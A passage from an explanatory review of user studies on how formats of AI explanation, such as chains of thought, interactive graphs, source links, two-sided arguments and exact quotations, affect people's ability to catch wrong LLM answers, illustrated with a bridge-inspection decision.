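Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found a clear benefit from structure. They had 125 undergraduates each judge ten solutions to school maths problems in one of four formats, three of them interactive. In the graph format, each number had its own box, and lines showed which calculations connected the numbers. The three interactive formats also put a summary of the problem beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour.

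| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected all of them would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. A format could therefore raise the number of correct verdicts just by making students more suspicious. Students can't locate the faulty step through suspicion alone, so the 19-point gain in locating it is better evidence that the graph helped. The study provides very little evidence about false alarms because each student saw only one correct solution. The three interactive formats also didn't differ reliably, so the colours and summaries may have mattered as much as the graph.

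The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same steps so that students could trace each number to its source, whereas Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 write a new solution for each format. A plan adds text to read without making the arithmetic easier to check. For the bridge, a diagram linking "loads have fallen" to the gauge records would probably help more than a "plan" heading.

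Both studies used problems that a careful reader could mostly check from the page, which isn't true of the bridge. Argument maps, which show claims with the reasons for and against them, might suit cases like the bridge better. *Glassbox* (2026) describes a system that draws these maps from a model's reasoning. The model was mostly about as accurate as it was with a plain chain of thought, though accuracy fell by about five points in the worst cases. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the maps help people find planted errors.

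### Reasons also make wrong answers convincing

People often have to decide how far to trust an answer they can't verify. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 adults eight difficult factual questions, each with an AI response. The responses came from real systems but were attributed to a fictional one called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, and the researchers varied whether each came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

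| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether or not it was right. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. The best choice of what to show people depends on how reliable the system is. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and people were right 53% of the time with sources alone and 48% with explanations alone. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, they would have been right 74% of the time with both sources and explanations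 and 69% with sources alone.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared different kinds of explanation. High-school graduates, 25 per condition, saw answers to science and maths problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
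|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't quite support this. The chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, and people's overall accuracy was 60.4% in both conditions. The seven-point drop in accepted wrong answers with two-sided arguments could also be due to chance. If the drop is real, two-sided arguments would suit the county, because wrongly postponing an inspection is worse than doing one that could have waited.

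People rated the one-sided argument as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, calling it helpful 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. But a different model had written that argument after seeing the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one, as people did here.

A reader's own opinion also makes errors harder to catch. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when its reasoning was flawed. Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice, so an engineer who already thinks the bridge is sound may well overlook a budget shortfall that the justification leaves out. The justification can also change her opinion. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), model-written arguments shifted people's judgements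 of how plausible an answer was, even on common-sense questions where they hardly needed help.

### Removing a contradiction can remove a warning

Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent. This suggests that contradictions helped people catch errors, but the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions may explain part of the difference.

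A system that uses a solver to remove contradictions before anyone sees them could therefore make its errors harder to catch. The reader benefits if the repair also corrects the answer, but otherwise she loses a reason to doubt a wrong one. Suppose someone had made Theta's three contradictory explanations consistent without correcting the answers, and people had treated them like the other consistent explanations. Agreement with wrong answers that came with explanations would have risen from about 80% to 83% overall, and by nearly 14 points for the three answers affected. This could well happen, since REFLEX's repairs hardly improved accuracy.

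Kim and colleagues suggest having software find contradictions and highlight them for the reader. A system could also repair its beliefs and show the engineer what it changed. Highlighting could lead people to reject right answers, though, because a right answer can come with a faulty argument, as often happened with VeriCoT. The study can't show how often people would do this, because none of Theta's right answers had a contradictory explanation.

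### Which reasons help a reader predict the model?

An explanation can also be useful if it lets a reader predict the model's other answers. Hase and Potts rewarded this in training. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) had already defined a similar measure in which a person makes the predictions.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several forms of explanation in this way, but with models as readers instead of people. A small open model answered a question about a passage. GPT-5-mini then predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without the explanation. The table shows how much each form improved the predictions, with the range across three small models.

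| Form of explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8 to 9 |
| Post-hoc reasons | 3 to 4 |
| Influential text, rewritten to read more smoothly | about 2 |
| The most influential word alone | −1 to 1 |

Chains of thought helped most, and the pattern was similar when DeepSeek-R1 was the reader for one of the models. One chain of thought included the observation that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded.

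That remark would help anyone answer the question, whichever model they were trying to predict. When Hong and Roth used one model's chains of thought to predict other models' answers, much of the benefit remained. With Llama 3's chains of thought, the gain was 24 points for its own answers and an average of 18 for the other models' answers. So most of the gain came from information about the passage, and the gain doesn't show that the chain of thought was faithful. People might also gain less than GPT-5-mini did, especially from long explanations.

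### Checking sources instead of coherence

*Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”* proposes making each claim easy to check against its source. The AI system finds the most original source it can, quotes the relevant passage exactly and names whoever wrote it. It labels its inferences so that readers don't mistake them for evidence. A second, simpler AI system checks that the quotation is accurate. The reader can expand the quotation to see the full document with the passage highlighted.

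Checking claims against quotations is different from judging coherence. To check ten reasons for contradictions, the engineer would have to compare 45 pairs, and she could still miss a conflict among three or more. With ten quotations, she makes ten comparisons, one for each claim. If the bypass notice gives an opening date of next spring, she also knows which claim is false, which she couldn't learn from a contradiction alone. But she still has to judge whether each source is trustworthy, and she can't do that from the quotation.

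Links alone may not be enough, because people often don't open them. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. However, people who choose to click may be more careful anyway. Showing the quotation beside the claim avoids the need to click.

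In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people judged facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. Some people had the whole article, some had three passages that software had picked by matching words, and some had an explanation written by a model. Those with the passages were about as accurate as those with the whole article, and faster. Those with the explanation were also fast, but they missed more errors. The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. They also suggest that the whole article may work better than passages when the facts are complicated.

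A reader of the easy-verification proposal objected that it works only if someone has already stated the fact in a suitable form. The author replied that the AI system could write its own explanation, check it against the sources and keep those sources in view. In the bridge case, the system could quote the gauge records and the date the bypass opened, but "the inspection can wait two years" is an inference, so the engineer would still have to judge whether the evidence supports it. Even an exact quotation can mislead her. "No cracks found" might come from an inspection report that also describes badly corroded bearings, so she needs to be able to open the full report too.
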